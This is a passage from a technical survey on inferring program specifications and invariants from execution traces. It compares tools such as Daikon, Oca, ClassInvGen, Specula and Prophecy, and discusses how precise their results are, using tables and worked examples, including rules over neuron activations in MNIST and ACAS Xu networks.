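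A bug in Math shows why it can be useful to keep an invariant that the code doesn't guarantee. A method adds up squared errors, so its result should never be negative, but rounding made it about −0.000000000000007 for one input. Both tools had inferred that the result is never negative because that was true in all the observed tests. A verifier that modeled the rounding exactly would have refuted this invariant, and Houdini would have deleted it.

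Oca was also cheaper to run overall:

| | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the 11 projects | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |
| Model fees | About $55 | None |

Daikon spent more than half of its time on one project, Netty, and was faster than Oca on four of the others. It could not use complete traces for Netty, Dubbo or libGDX. Netty's traces took 60 hours to record and filled 2.3 terabytes before Daikon crashed. The researchers therefore recorded the first five executions of each program point and only a sample of the later ones.

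The totals leave out the failed attempts, so they understate what complete traces would have required. Sampling may also have changed Daikon's results, because a skipped execution might have refuted a false invariant or supplied the evidence Daikon needed to report a true one. None of the three projects was part of the bug comparison.

### Models that also write the tests

Oca depends on a project's existing tests. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025), a tool for C++, uses the same model to propose object invariants and to write the tests that check them. These tests call the class's methods in various orders but contain no expected results, because their only purpose is to refute invariants. Like Oca, ClassInvGen bases its proposed invariants on code, comments and variable names.

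Because the model writes each invariant as a small program, it can express properties of complicated structures. For example, in one type of search tree, the two branches below any node may differ in height by at most 1. ClassInvGen checks this by walking the whole tree, which none of Daikon's templates can do.

The ClassInvGen evaluation used nine common data structures and a separate set of unit tests. Without filtering, 77 percent of the model's invariants passed those tests. After filtering with the model's own tests and one round of repairs, all the remaining invariants passed.

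But passing those unit tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven false invariants from Daikon also passed. One was that the elements of a list are always in increasing order, which held in both sets of tests only because they happened to add the elements that way. Sun and colleagues also reviewed ClassInvGen's invariants by hand and found them all correct, though they were judging their own tool.

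An outside expert judged a harder case. ClassInvGen produced 56 invariants for a 1,635-line class in Z3, a widely used theorem prover, and one of Z3's main authors sorted them:

| Judgment | Distinct invariants |
|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 11 |
| Correct, but of limited use | 5 |
| Correct, but useless | 16 |
| Incorrect | 2 |

The remaining 22 were repetitions. Two of the 11 useful invariants had been written by Z3's developers and removed from the code by the researchers before the experiment. Z3 is open source, so the model may have reproduced them from its training data.

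A language model can also write tests to refute candidate properties from another source. Balestra and colleagues (2026) did this for SpecFuzzer, which generates candidate properties and tests them on program runs. According to Arvan and colleagues' summary, the new tests eliminated up to 12 percent of the invalid properties and improved precision by up to 7 percent without reducing recall. The model's knowledge affects only the choice of inputs, and the program's behavior on those inputs determines which properties survive, as in active learning.

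### Specifications from tests alone

In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu and colleagues withhold the program's code from the language model, because companies may not want to reveal it. The model receives only the method's interface, the test code and the values recorded before and after each call. A bounded model checker running on the company's own computers then checks the proposed specification against the program's code, examining every run up to a fixed length. If the checker finds a counterexample, the language model tries again.

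This design seems to force the model to learn from behavior, but the researchers' own example shows that it doesn't have to. A method deposits money in an account and also updates a hidden checksum:

| Balance before | Amount | Checksum before | Checksum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 162 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 100 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 224 |

The tests check only the balance, yet the model correctly proposed that each deposit adds 31 times the amount to the checksum. The recorded values fit this rule, but they fit equally well with the rule that the new checksum is always 7 plus 31 times the amount. That rule would fail on a second deposit, which no test made. The model must have chosen between the two using its general knowledge of how programs work. The checker then verified the chosen rule against the code.

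The researchers tested the model on 22 small programming tasks. It produced an acceptable specification for 11 of them, seven on the first attempt. For nine others it used notation that the checker didn't support, and for the last two it ran out of attempts. An acceptable specification agreed with the code within the checker's limits and allowed all the recorded behavior, but it could still be weak.

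The tasks also had names such as `abs` and `bubbleSort`, so the model may have been able to infer what the code should do from the names alone. The tasks may have been in its training data as well. Liu and colleagues plan to hide the names and use private industrial software, which would better test what a model can learn from the runs.

### Specula

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), designed for distributed and concurrent systems, uses traces only to check a simplified model of how the system behaves. Language-model agents write this model and the invariants that the system should satisfy. They derive the invariants from code, comments, documentation, tests, reported problems and the history of changes.

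The database MongoDB shows why the written sources matter. It copies data between servers much as a standard protocol does. That protocol counts an entry as committed only once most servers have it in durable storage. But users can configure MongoDB to commit entries that are still only in memory, which is faster. Traces could show that this happens but not whether it is a mistake. Specula used the change history to determine that it was deliberate, and so used a weaker invariant.

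Specula checks the behavioral model by recording real runs and testing whether the model allows them. The agents sometimes fix a mismatch by making the model too permissive. For instance, a model that lets servers vote for any candidate will accept every recorded election, even when the servers followed much stricter rules. Specula therefore also checks the model against the invariants, which can reveal that it allows too much.

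A model checker then searches the finished model for violations. Houdini would delete a violated invariant, but Specula treats the violation as a possible bug. The model, the invariant or the system could be wrong, so Specula tries to reproduce the violation in the real system.

Cheng and colleagues report 249 bugs in 48 systems. The model checker found 200 of them, and the agents found the rest while reading the code and building the models. The researchers claim no false positives, because Specula reproduced every bug in the real code. But reproducing a behavior shows only that it can happen, and a system's developers may have intended it. The researchers have reported 89 bugs to developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

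## How reliable are the inferred specifications?

In 2002, Nimmer and Ernst reported in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* that Daikon had a precision of 96 percent. In 2026, Arvan, Ernst and colleagues judged only 24 percent of a sample of Daikon's invariants to be valid. Both results can be right, because the studies used different programs, tests and definitions of a correct invariant. Studies of mined ordering rules often use yet another definition, by which a rule is good if breaking it causes a bug.

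### What ESC/Java could prove

Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon on 11 Java programs, inserted the invariants it inferred into the code and checked them with the verifier ESC/Java. The programs had 4,886 lines in total, about half of them comments or blank. Three programs came from a data-structures textbook, one from Java's standard library and seven from a programming course at MIT.

To measure recall, the researchers had to decide which invariants Daikon should have found. They chose those that ESC/Java needs to prove that a program will never stop with a runtime error, such as reading past the end of an array. Several sets of invariants can do this, so for each program they used the set that required the fewest changes to Daikon's output. These were the totals:

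| | Invariants |
|---|---|
| Daikon reported them and ESC/Java proved them | 530 |
| Daikon reported them but ESC/Java could not prove them | 24 |
| ESC/Java needed them but Daikon did not report them | 55 |

Precision is therefore 530 out of 554, or 96 percent, and recall is 530 out of 585, or 91 percent. But this recall measures only whether Daikon found enough to rule out crashes. The `withdraw` procedure can't crash, so failing to find that the result equals balance − amount would not have lowered Daikon's recall.

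Most of the 24 unproved invariants were true, including all ten for a program that represents polynomials. That program never stores a coefficient of zero, and Daikon correctly reported that its `get` method never returns zero. ESC/Java couldn't prove this because its language can't describe the contents of Java collections. But ESC/Java can also accept a false invariant, because it ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that each loop runs at most once.

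Of the 55 missing invariants, 48 came from two programs. One was a queue stored in an array, where its contents can wrap around from the end of the array to the beginning. The rule for which positions are empty was too complicated for Daikon's templates. The other was the largest program, which computes driving directions. It accounted for 35 of the missing invariants, and at least 12 of these were necessary only because of ESC/Java's limitations.

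The researchers also left some things out of the count:

- They ignored invariants that ESC/Java's language can't express, including many about sequences. The 96 percent doesn't cover these.
- They removed redundant invariants by hand. This made the result look slightly worse, because ESC/Java could prove almost all of them.
- They skipped 7 of the 25 classes in the driving program. Three of these ran so often that the traces would have been too large, and three others gave Daikon too little data.

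The tests had the largest effect. Two programs came without any, and the textbook's tests called each method only a few times, so the researchers added more, using failed proofs as a guide. The tests for the queue, for example, never made it wrap around, and those for dividing polynomials never used a negative coefficient with a numerator other than −1. Daikon reported these accidental patterns as invariants, ESC/Java failed to prove them, and the researchers added tests that refuted them. The 96 percent therefore describes Daikon's output with the extended tests, not the original ones. Extending the tests took less than half an hour for every program except the driving program, which took three hours.

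Programs that already had system tests, which run a larger application that uses the code, needed few or no additions to their tests. Unit tests, which check one component in isolation, worked less well. They concentrate on unusual cases and make few calls, so the values Daikon records differ from those in normal use.

One false positive led the researchers to a bug. Daikon reported that the elements of a `Vector`, a growable array in Java's standard library, were never null when a program converted the `Vector` to text. But elements can be null, and the conversion then fails. The researchers' first tests had not revealed this error, which Java's developers had already fixed in a later version.

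### The effect of poor tests

In a companion study, Nimmer and Ernst, in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, deliberately gave Daikon poor tests. They used the three textbook programs again, with two sets of tests. The "tiny" tests were the example code that came with each program. For the "small" tests, one of the researchers spent three to five minutes improving that code. The last column gives the results with the extended tests from the 11-program study:

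| Program | Tiny tests: precision, recall | Small tests: precision, recall | Extended tests: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint sets | 65%, 57% | 71%, 74% | 100%, 100% |
| Stack | 54%, 52% | 83%, 73% | 100%, 100% |
| Queue | 37%, 44% | 47%, 56% | 100%, 76% |

The comparison is approximate because the companion study used slightly different versions of the programs and also required that the code calling them be free of runtime errors. Still, as the tests improved, the same tool's precision on nearly the same code rose from 37 to 100 percent. For the stack, the number of calls rose from 32 to 141 and then to about 1,000.

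The purpose of the poor tests was to see whether inaccurate results would still help people. The researchers analyzed the work of 33 experienced programmers, none of whom had used ESC/Java before. Each tried to verify two of the three programs. (This appears to be the comparison of Daikon and Houdini mentioned earlier, for which Ernst gives 41 participants.)

Programmers who started from Daikon's results wrote more correct invariants than those who did not, and took no longer, even though ESC/Java could not prove between 17 and 63 percent of the invariants Daikon gave them. A false positive does little harm here because ESC/Java warns about it and the programmer can delete it. It would do more harm if the programmer relied on the invariant without a verifier.

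### What reviewers considered valid

Arvan and colleagues used human reviewers instead of a verifier. They drew 50 invariants from Daikon's output and 50 from Oca's, covering 19 methods in six large Java projects. One researcher removed everything that identified the tool and rewrote Daikon's invariants as Java expressions. Two others read the code and judged each invariant independently. They called an invariant valid if it followed from the program's semantics and the intent its programmers expressed, and a false positive if the tool reported it only because no test refuted it. A third researcher settled disagreements.

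| Tool | Valid | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Daikon | 12 | 38 |
| Oca | 41 | 9 |

The two reviewers agreed on 89 of the 100 invariants. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported value of 0.78 implies a chance agreement of about 50 percent, since (0.89 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.78. The reviewers applied the criterion fairly consistently, though they disagreed on about one invariant in nine.

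The sample is small, with 50 invariants from each tool. If these were independent random draws, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the false positive rate would be about 63 to 86 percent for Daikon and 10 to 31 percent for Oca. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because invariants from the same method tend to be right or wrong together, but the intervals are far apart. The results may also be biased, because the reviewers were judging their own tool and the blinding may have been incomplete. For example, only Oca can produce an invariant that calls one of the project's own methods, so reviewers could have recognized its source.

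Daikon also had a disadvantage on three of the six projects, where it had only the sampled traces mentioned earlier.

These results are compatible with the 96 percent from 2002. Arvan and colleagues used the projects' existing tests, while Nimmer and Ernst extended theirs until Daikon stopped reporting properties that were obviously accidents of the tests. The companion study shows that poor tests alone can reduce Daikon's precision to 37 percent on a short textbook program. The 2002 count also left out everything that ESC/Java's language couldn't express, while the 2026 reviewers judged everything in their sample. The six projects are also much larger than the 2002 programs, and their methods often handle complicated objects that a few tests can't exercise thoroughly.

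Percentages also don't show how much each tool reports. Daikon reported about 498,000 invariants for the six projects and Oca about 20,500. If the sample's rates held for all of them, about 120,000 of Daikon's invariants would be valid and 380,000 false, compared with about 17,000 valid and 3,700 false for Oca. The researchers didn't design the sample to support such totals, but the rough sizes show the trade-off. Daikon may well find more valid invariants, but a user would have to search for them among far more false ones.

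Some studies compare a tool's output with another tool's output instead of with the program. Arvan and colleagues mention a model that Pei and colleagues trained to predict Daikon's invariants from source code alone. It reached 86 percent precision and recall, measured against Daikon's output on 200 runs per program. If Daikon had reported that the amount is never above 500, predicting that invariant would have counted as correct, whether or not the program guaranteed it.

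### How often a broken rule is a bug

Programmers who want to find bugs mainly need to know whether a violation of the specification deserves their attention. In *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016), Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues studied this for rules about Java's standard library. They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects with JavaMOP, a tool that monitors a program and reports each place where it breaks a rule.

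They used 199 rules. Other researchers had written 182 of them by hand, based on sentences in Java's official documentation that say what a program must or should do. The other 17 came from 223 finite automata that Michael Pradel and colleagues had mined from large traces.

Two reviewers examined each violation from the projects' own tests. They classified it as a likely bug, a false alarm or too hard to judge:

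| | Handwritten rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Likely bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to judge | 12 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate, without the hard cases | 82.81% | 97.89% |

Both rates would probably have been even higher if the researchers had not excluded some specifications. They rejected 206 of the mined automata after a brief inspection, for instance because they were too large to understand or imposed an order on unrelated methods. They also ignored violations of 21 handwritten rules that were clearly faulty or could not reveal functional bugs.

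The handwritten rules show that most of the problem doesn't come from mining. People wrote them from the documentation, with no traces and no inference involved, and five out of six violations were still false alarms. The most frequently violated rule among those inspected concerns iterators, objects that step through a collection one element at a time. It says that a program must call `hasNext()`, and get the answer "true", before each call to `next()`. This prevents a program from asking for an element that doesn't exist. But so does this code:

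```
if (!list.isEmpty()) {
    first = list.iterator().next();
}
```

A standard example in research on specification mining is the rule that code must call `hasNext()` before calling `next()` on an iterator. Of the 154 violations of this rule that the reviewers could judge, 150 were false alarms. For example, code that gets the first element of a non-empty list without calling `hasNext()` breaks the rule, but the element is certain to exist.

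Other rules described harmless mistakes. Two of them flag closing an output stream when this has no effect, such as when the stream is already closed. All 113 violations of these two rules were false alarms.

Mining adds its own errors. One mined automaton is similar to the iterator rule but also forbids calling `hasNext()` twice in a row, even though doing so is safe. It lacks a transition from a state back to itself, the kind that state merging is supposed to find. About 98 percent of its reported violations were false alarms.

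By these figures, a programmer would have to inspect about 6 violations of the handwritten rules to find one bug, or about 48 violations of the mined rules. The second number is uncertain because it depends on only four bugs. Three of them also violated handwritten rules. The only new bug was in a program that removed the first element of a list without checking whether the list was empty.

A false-alarm rate gives the most weight to the rules that programs break most often, and counting rules instead gives a different result. Only 11 of the 182 handwritten rules led to a bug, compared with 3 of the 17 mined ones. That doesn't mean the mined rules are better, since the 17 are what remained of 223.

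The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of programs and filters. In seven earlier mining papers listed by Legunsen and colleagues, it ranged from 0 to 73.9 percent. Pradel and colleagues had reported 49 percent in their own evaluation, which covered 12 programs and used additional heuristics to discard doubtful violations. Few of the earlier researchers had asked the programs' developers whether the bugs were real.

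Legunsen and colleagues sent 95 proposed fixes to developers, who had accepted 74 and rejected 3 by the time of publication. This is stronger evidence than the reviewers' opinion alone, but a developer can accept a fix without agreeing that there was a bug. A developer of Joda-Time, a popular library for dates and times that accounted for 40 of the accepted fixes, accepted one while doubting that it was necessary. The reviewers may also have dismissed some real bugs as false alarms, because they didn't know the projects well. Each reviewer took between 4 and 54 minutes to judge a violation, and the researchers spent about 1,200 hours on inspections and fixes.

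The false-alarm rate for handwritten rules was similar outside these 200 projects. Three years later, in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 larger and more actively maintained projects. They inspected all 742 violations and found that 85.95 percent were false alarms. They did not test the mined rules again because these had revealed so few additional bugs.

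### Giving more weight to good code

Choosing better evidence can improve a miner. In *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (2012), Le Goues and Weimer argue that earlier miners produced so many false positives partly because they treated all code as equally likely to be correct. A path through old, well-tested code is a better guide to correct behavior than a path through code recently copied by a newcomer.

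The study looked at rules of the form "a must eventually be followed by b", such as opening and then closing a file. The tool gets its traces by reading the source code and listing up to 30 possible paths through each method, not by recording real runs. Recorded runs pose the same problem of telling a required order from a common one, and the approach could also apply to them.

Le Goues and Weimer call a rule a false positive if a program can break it and still be correct. One of their examples is that `hasNext` must be followed by `getNext`. The two calls often occur together, but a program may check whether there is another element and then decide not to fetch it. (The rule in the study by Legunsen and colleagues goes in the other direction, from `next` back to `hasNext`.)

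To judge the quality of the code on each path, the tool uses seven measures:

- how recently and how often programmers have changed the code
- how much of the project its last author has written
- whether someone appears to have copied it from elsewhere
- how readable it is, according to a model trained on people's ratings
- whether the path is logically possible
- how often the program is likely to take the path
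- how many other paths there are through the same code

Two candidate rules from Ptolemy II, a program for modeling designs, show how this helps. One says that a request for read access must be followed by a signal that the reading is done, which is a real requirement. The other says that a call to `isConstant` must be followed by one to `isEvaluated`, which isn't. An earlier miner that relied on frequency ranked the two close together. But the code that obeys the real rule looks better than the code that breaks it, and for the false rule it is the other way round:

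| | Real rule: paths that obey it | Real rule: paths that break it | False rule: paths that obey it | False rule: paths that break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of taking the path | 39% | 4% | 31% | 58% |
| Readability, from 0 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Average revision of last change, out of 29,324 | 15,387 | 20,884 | 25,189 | 19,238 |

Breaking an inferred rule is a sign of poor code only if the rule is real, because code that breaks a real rule contains a bug, and bugs are more common in poor code.

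The researchers combined these measures with the frequencies that earlier miners used. They fitted a linear formula to rules that people had already labeled as real or false, so that the miner reports a rule if its score exceeds a cutoff. They then tested two cutoffs on 12 Java programs with more than 1.5 million lines of code. The "normal" setting balances precision and recall, and the "precise" setting maximizes precision:

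| | Normal setting | Precise setting |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among the reported rules | 63% | 3% |
| Real rules, compared with the researchers' previous miner | 72% as many | 34% as many |
| Methods that break the real rules | 884 | 355 |

On one million lines of Java, 69 of the 649 rules the previous miner reported were real, a false-positive rate of 89 percent. For the frequency-based miner, 13 of 2,808 were real, a false-positive rate of 99.5 percent. The new miner is much more precise, but its 3 percent setting misses more than half of the real rules that its normal setting finds.

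The only false positive at the precise setting was a rule that a program must commit any database transaction it begins. A program may instead cancel the transaction by calling `rollback`. Nearly all the code, good and bad, used `commit`, so code quality couldn't show that `rollback` was also allowed.

The quality measures also helped the previous miner, which found all 86 of its real rules using only the best 45 percent of the paths. It found 65 percent of the rules using the best quarter of the paths, but only 2 percent using the worst quarter. So collecting more poor traces is unlikely to help much.

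The 3 percent is not comparable with the 97.89 percent for the 17 mined automata, because Le Goues and Weimer counted false rules, while Legunsen and colleagues counted false alarms. A rule can be real even if most of its violations are harmless or impossible in practice. Le Goues and Weimer didn't check whether the 355 methods contain actual bugs. They and their colleagues were also the ones who judged the rules, though this may not have introduced much error, since they changed only one of the 120 judgments they rechecked.

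### What random runs can guarantee

All these figures come from particular programs and judges. If the runs are independent random draws from a single source, such as a bank's real withdrawals, one can also calculate in advance how often an inferred property can fail. Daikon's chance test doesn't give this figure because it assumes that a variable's values are evenly spread, whereas the calculation below makes no assumption about the values.

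Consider a candidate that fails on more than a fraction ε of the runs from this source. The probability that it survives n random runs is less than

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

A tool that tests m candidates gives chance m opportunities to let a bad one through. The probability that at least one candidate with a failure rate above ε survives is therefore at most

m · e^(−εn)

Let δ be the risk that the user will accept. Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives

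ε = ln(m/δ) / n

So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every surviving candidate fails on at most this fraction of runs from the same source. The reasoning is the same as for the random tests that replace Angluin's equivalence queries. With a million candidates, 1,000 runs and a risk of 5 percent, ε is about 1.7 percent. Here are some other cases for the same risk:

| Candidates | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
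|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.030% | 0.0030% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.099% | 0.0099% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.017% |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from one candidate to a million raises it by a factor of less than six, and compensating for that takes less than six times as many runs. This helps tools such as Daikon, which test enormous numbers of candidates.

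m must include every candidate the tool could have reported, not just those it did report. When Daikon reports that the amount is never above 500, it takes the 500 from the trace, and a trace with a different maximum would have produced a different bound. If the bound could be any 32-bit integer, this template contributes about 4.3 billion candidates for each variable. For a million variables, the limit after 1,000 runs rises from 1.7 to 3.9 percent.

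Here n must count independent runs, so in the array-sum experiment it is the 100 arrays, not the 1,100 visits to the loop head. With a million candidates, this gives a limit of 17 percent. The formula doesn't apply to most test suites, because programmers choose tests deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

Even where the guarantee applies, a reported invariant can be false. One that fails on 1 percent of runs satisfies a failure-rate limit of 1.7 percent, but it isn't true of the program. A tool could therefore meet the guarantee while most of the invariants it reports are false.

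Rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose one withdrawal in 10,000 overdraws the account. The property "the result is never negative" then has a 90 percent chance of holding in all of 1,000 random withdrawals. A bank that handles a million withdrawals a day would still have about 100 overdrafts daily.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the runs come from a different source. If all the observed runs come from a bank branch that limits withdrawals to 500, the property "the amount is never above 500" holds on all of them, however many the tool observes, but it might fail on half of the withdrawals at a branch without that limit.

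An attacker changes the source on purpose. In the flawed Java TLS library, the property "the server accepts only encrypted data" could hold for millions of ordinary connections, yet an attacker who knows about the flaw can make it fail every time.

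## Can rules over neuron activations specify a network's behavior?

A neural network is a program, but its code is little help in understanding its behavior, which depends on many numbers set during training. Developers train the network on examples and often never write down what it should do. But they can record the values inside it while it runs, much as Daikon records variables. Prophecy, a tool from researchers at NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, searches these records for rules about the network's output.

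### Neurons and activations

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. A common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is "on" for a given input if its activation is above 0 and "off" otherwise. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer computes a score for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

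Each input to the network corresponds to one program run, a layer to a program point, and the activations to the recorded values. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) compares a pattern of on and off neurons to a path through a program. Each ReLU acts like an `if` statement, and inputs with the same pattern take the same path. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) explains that this is why proofs about networks take so much computation.

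### How Prophecy finds rules

Prophecy looks for layer properties. A layer property states that a condition on the activations of one layer implies a stated property of the network's output:

for every input x, σ(F_l(x)) implies P(F(x))

Here F_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l, and F(x) is the network's output. The user chooses the layer and the output property P, and Prophecy looks for the condition σ. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe these steps:

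1. **Record.** Prophecy runs the network on many inputs and stores the activations at the chosen layer.
2. **Label.** It notes for each input whether the output has property P, or simply which class the network chose.
3. **Fit a decision tree.** The tree predicts this label by asking about one neuron at a time.
4. **Extract the rules.** Each path through the tree is a list of conditions. Prophecy keeps a path only if it is pure, meaning that all the training inputs that follow it have the same label.
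5. **Test.** It measures the precision and recall of each rule on inputs that it has not used before.
6. **Prove.** It asks Marabou, a solver for neural networks, whether the rule always holds.

This is the same guess-and-check loop, with a decision tree generating the guesses. The rules still have a fixed form, as Daikon's do. The 2019 version allowed only rules about whether neurons are on or off. The current version also allows rules that compare an activation with a number, but neither version allows rules that compare two neurons.

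P can also be "the network's answer is correct", but Marabou can't check that, because nobody has the correct answer for every possible input. Gopinath and colleagues had this problem when they wanted to prove that a network's predictions of airfoil noise were within 0.192 of the true value. They instead used a weaker property, that the predictions stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs already observed.

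### A two-neuron example

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

It chooses label 1 if h1 is greater than h2, and label 2 otherwise. Four runs might look like this:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 (on) | 0 (off) | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 (off) | 3 (on) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 2 |

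The runs support the rule "h1 on and h2 off implies label 1". The rule can also be proved, because h1 is above 0 and h2 equals 0, so h1 is greater than h2.

A decision tree would probably find a shorter rule, because "h1 on" already separates the top two rows from the others. This rule is also true, but proving it requires reasoning about the inputs. If h1 is on, then x1 is greater than x2, so x2 − x1 is negative and h2 must be off. The rule also covers every input that gets label 1, so it specifies that label completely.

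Few cases are this simple. The 2019 paper has a similar example in which the second neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and another layer follows. The first neuron is on for the inputs (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), which get label 1, and off for (0, 1), which gets label 2. A tree trained on these four inputs would produce the rule that label 1 follows whenever the first neuron is on. But the input (4, 3) also turns the first neuron on and gets label 2, so the rule is a false positive of the same kind as Daikon's. If (4, 3) is added to the training inputs, the tree adds the condition that the second neuron is off, and the resulting rule is true of the network.

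### Rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate Prophecy on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their network ends in a layer of 32 neurons followed by a layer of ten. They give three example rules:

| What the rule predicts | Condition | Training images that support it | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correctly recognized 2 | 15 of the 32 neurons are on or off as specified | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
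| A correctly recognized 5 | 12 limits on the activations of the ten neurons | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| A wrong answer | 7 limits on activations in the layer of 32 | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules were 100 percent precise on the training images, but only because Prophecy discards impure paths.

The rule for 2 applies to fewer than one in five of the 2s that the network recognizes. It leaves the network's behavior on the others unspecified, just as a contract leaves unspecified what happens when a call breaks its precondition. The rule is enough for someone who needs a guarantee only when its condition holds, but it poorly describes how the network recognizes a 2. Other paths through the tree may cover more of the 2s, but including them would make the specification longer. The rule for wrong answers misses 70 percent of the network's mistakes.

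The rule for 5 looks much better, but it appears to describe the output layer, where each of the ten neurons holds the score for one digit. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and limits eight of the other scores to 1,778.3 or less. Only the score for 9, which has a limit of 2,664, could then be higher than the score for 5. So the rule mostly restates that the network chooses the digit with the highest score. The 2019 paper warned that rules from a layer too close to the output can be uninteresting.

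### What the solver proves

To prove a rule, Marabou searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the condition but gets a different label. It treats the network as a set of linear equations plus an on-or-off choice for each ReLU. Prophecy runs a separate search for each of the other labels, so a rule about a digit takes nine searches. Each search finds a counterexample, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

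Even in its first proof attempt, Prophecy limits each pixel, and each neuron in the layer, to the range of values in the training images that support the rule. In the two-neuron example, the two supporting runs have x1 between 3 and 7 and x2 between 1 and 2. A proof within those ranges would not cover the input (100, 1), which meets the rule's condition.

If the first attempt doesn't succeed for every label, Prophecy narrows the claim:

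| Attempt | Allowed inputs | Allowed activations at the layer |
|---|---|---|
| First | The ranges in the supporting images | The ranges in the supporting images |
| Second | The same ranges | The exact values from one supporting image |
| Third | That one image | The exact values from that image |

The third attempt always succeeds, because Prophecy has already run the network on that image and its output is already known. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this guarantees the procedure ends. The second attempt proves hardly more, because the later layers receive only this layer's activations, so identical activations always produce the same output. "Proved" can therefore mean that the rule holds for a large region of possible images, or only that the network gives the same answer when it repeats a calculation. The user has to know which attempt succeeded to tell which meaning applies.

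The rule for 5 passed at the first attempt, in 15 seconds. The first attempt at the rule for 2 ran out of time on the labels 0, 1 and 3, but its partial result is useful because it shows that, within the observed ranges, the network never labels an image that meets the condition as any digit from 4 to 9. The whole process for the rule for 2 took 20 minutes.

The 2019 method had a less drastic fallback when a proof failed. It required more neurons to be on or off, without fixing their exact values, and discarded the rule if the proof still failed. Failed proofs were also informative, as with Houdini. Some counterexamples were images that closely resembled correctly labeled ones but got a different label.

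### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu system advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. It uses the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and some other data, to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 inputs to study one of its 45 networks, which has six layers of 50 neurons.

Their best rule used the fifth layer to predict "clear of conflict", and 109,417 of the inputs supported it. Reluplex, an earlier solver, could not prove the rule as the tree had found it. After the researchers strengthened the condition to cover 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, Reluplex proved the rule in five minutes. The strengthened rule may apply to fewer inputs than the original.

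The rule was still useful as an intermediate step, as Daikon's results were in the proofs about distributed algorithms. To prove that the advisory is "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is in a certain region, people can first prove that every input from that region meets the rule's condition, and then that the condition implies the advisory. The first proof involves only the layers up to the fifth, and people can reuse the second for other regions.

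The researchers tried this on three properties from earlier work. (A later version of the paper corrects the definitions of these properties.)

| Property | Direct proof | Proof using the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | No result after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For properties 2 and 3, the rule covered only part of the region, so the researchers split the work into many smaller checks and ran them in parallel. The last column gives the time for the longest check in the second stage, so total computation may not have fallen as much as it appears to from the table.

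The inferred rules also led to statements about the network's inputs. One was that for a particular distance and pair of angles, the advisory is "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them. They judged whether the network *should* behave this way, which could not be determined from the activations or the solver.

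The rules are unwieldy as a complete specification, though. The tree for the fifth layer produced 6,084 rules for a network with only 300 neurons in its hidden layers. The 776 rules for "weak left" had an average support of about five inputs, and the most general covered 120. With so little support, many of them could reflect chance patterns in the data.

### Patterns shared by a whole class

Researchers who verify image networks usually start by specifying, without any mining, that a small change to a known image should not change its label. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the changes used in a standard verification competition are far smaller than the differences between any two MNIST images of the same digit. Even if every training image passed, the proofs would not cover any new image. A broader specification is hard to write by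 hand because it would have to define in pixels what a 1 looks like.

Geng and colleagues instead look for neurons that nearly always behave the same way for a given digit. The digit's pattern lists a neuron as "on" if it is on for at least a fraction δ of that digit's training images, and as "off" if it is on for at most a fraction 1 − δ of them. The pattern ignores all other neurons. With δ = 1, every part of the pattern is a likely invariant. Lowering δ allows exceptions, so the pattern includes more neurons and fewer images match all of it.

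Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 test images:

| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29% | 1 |
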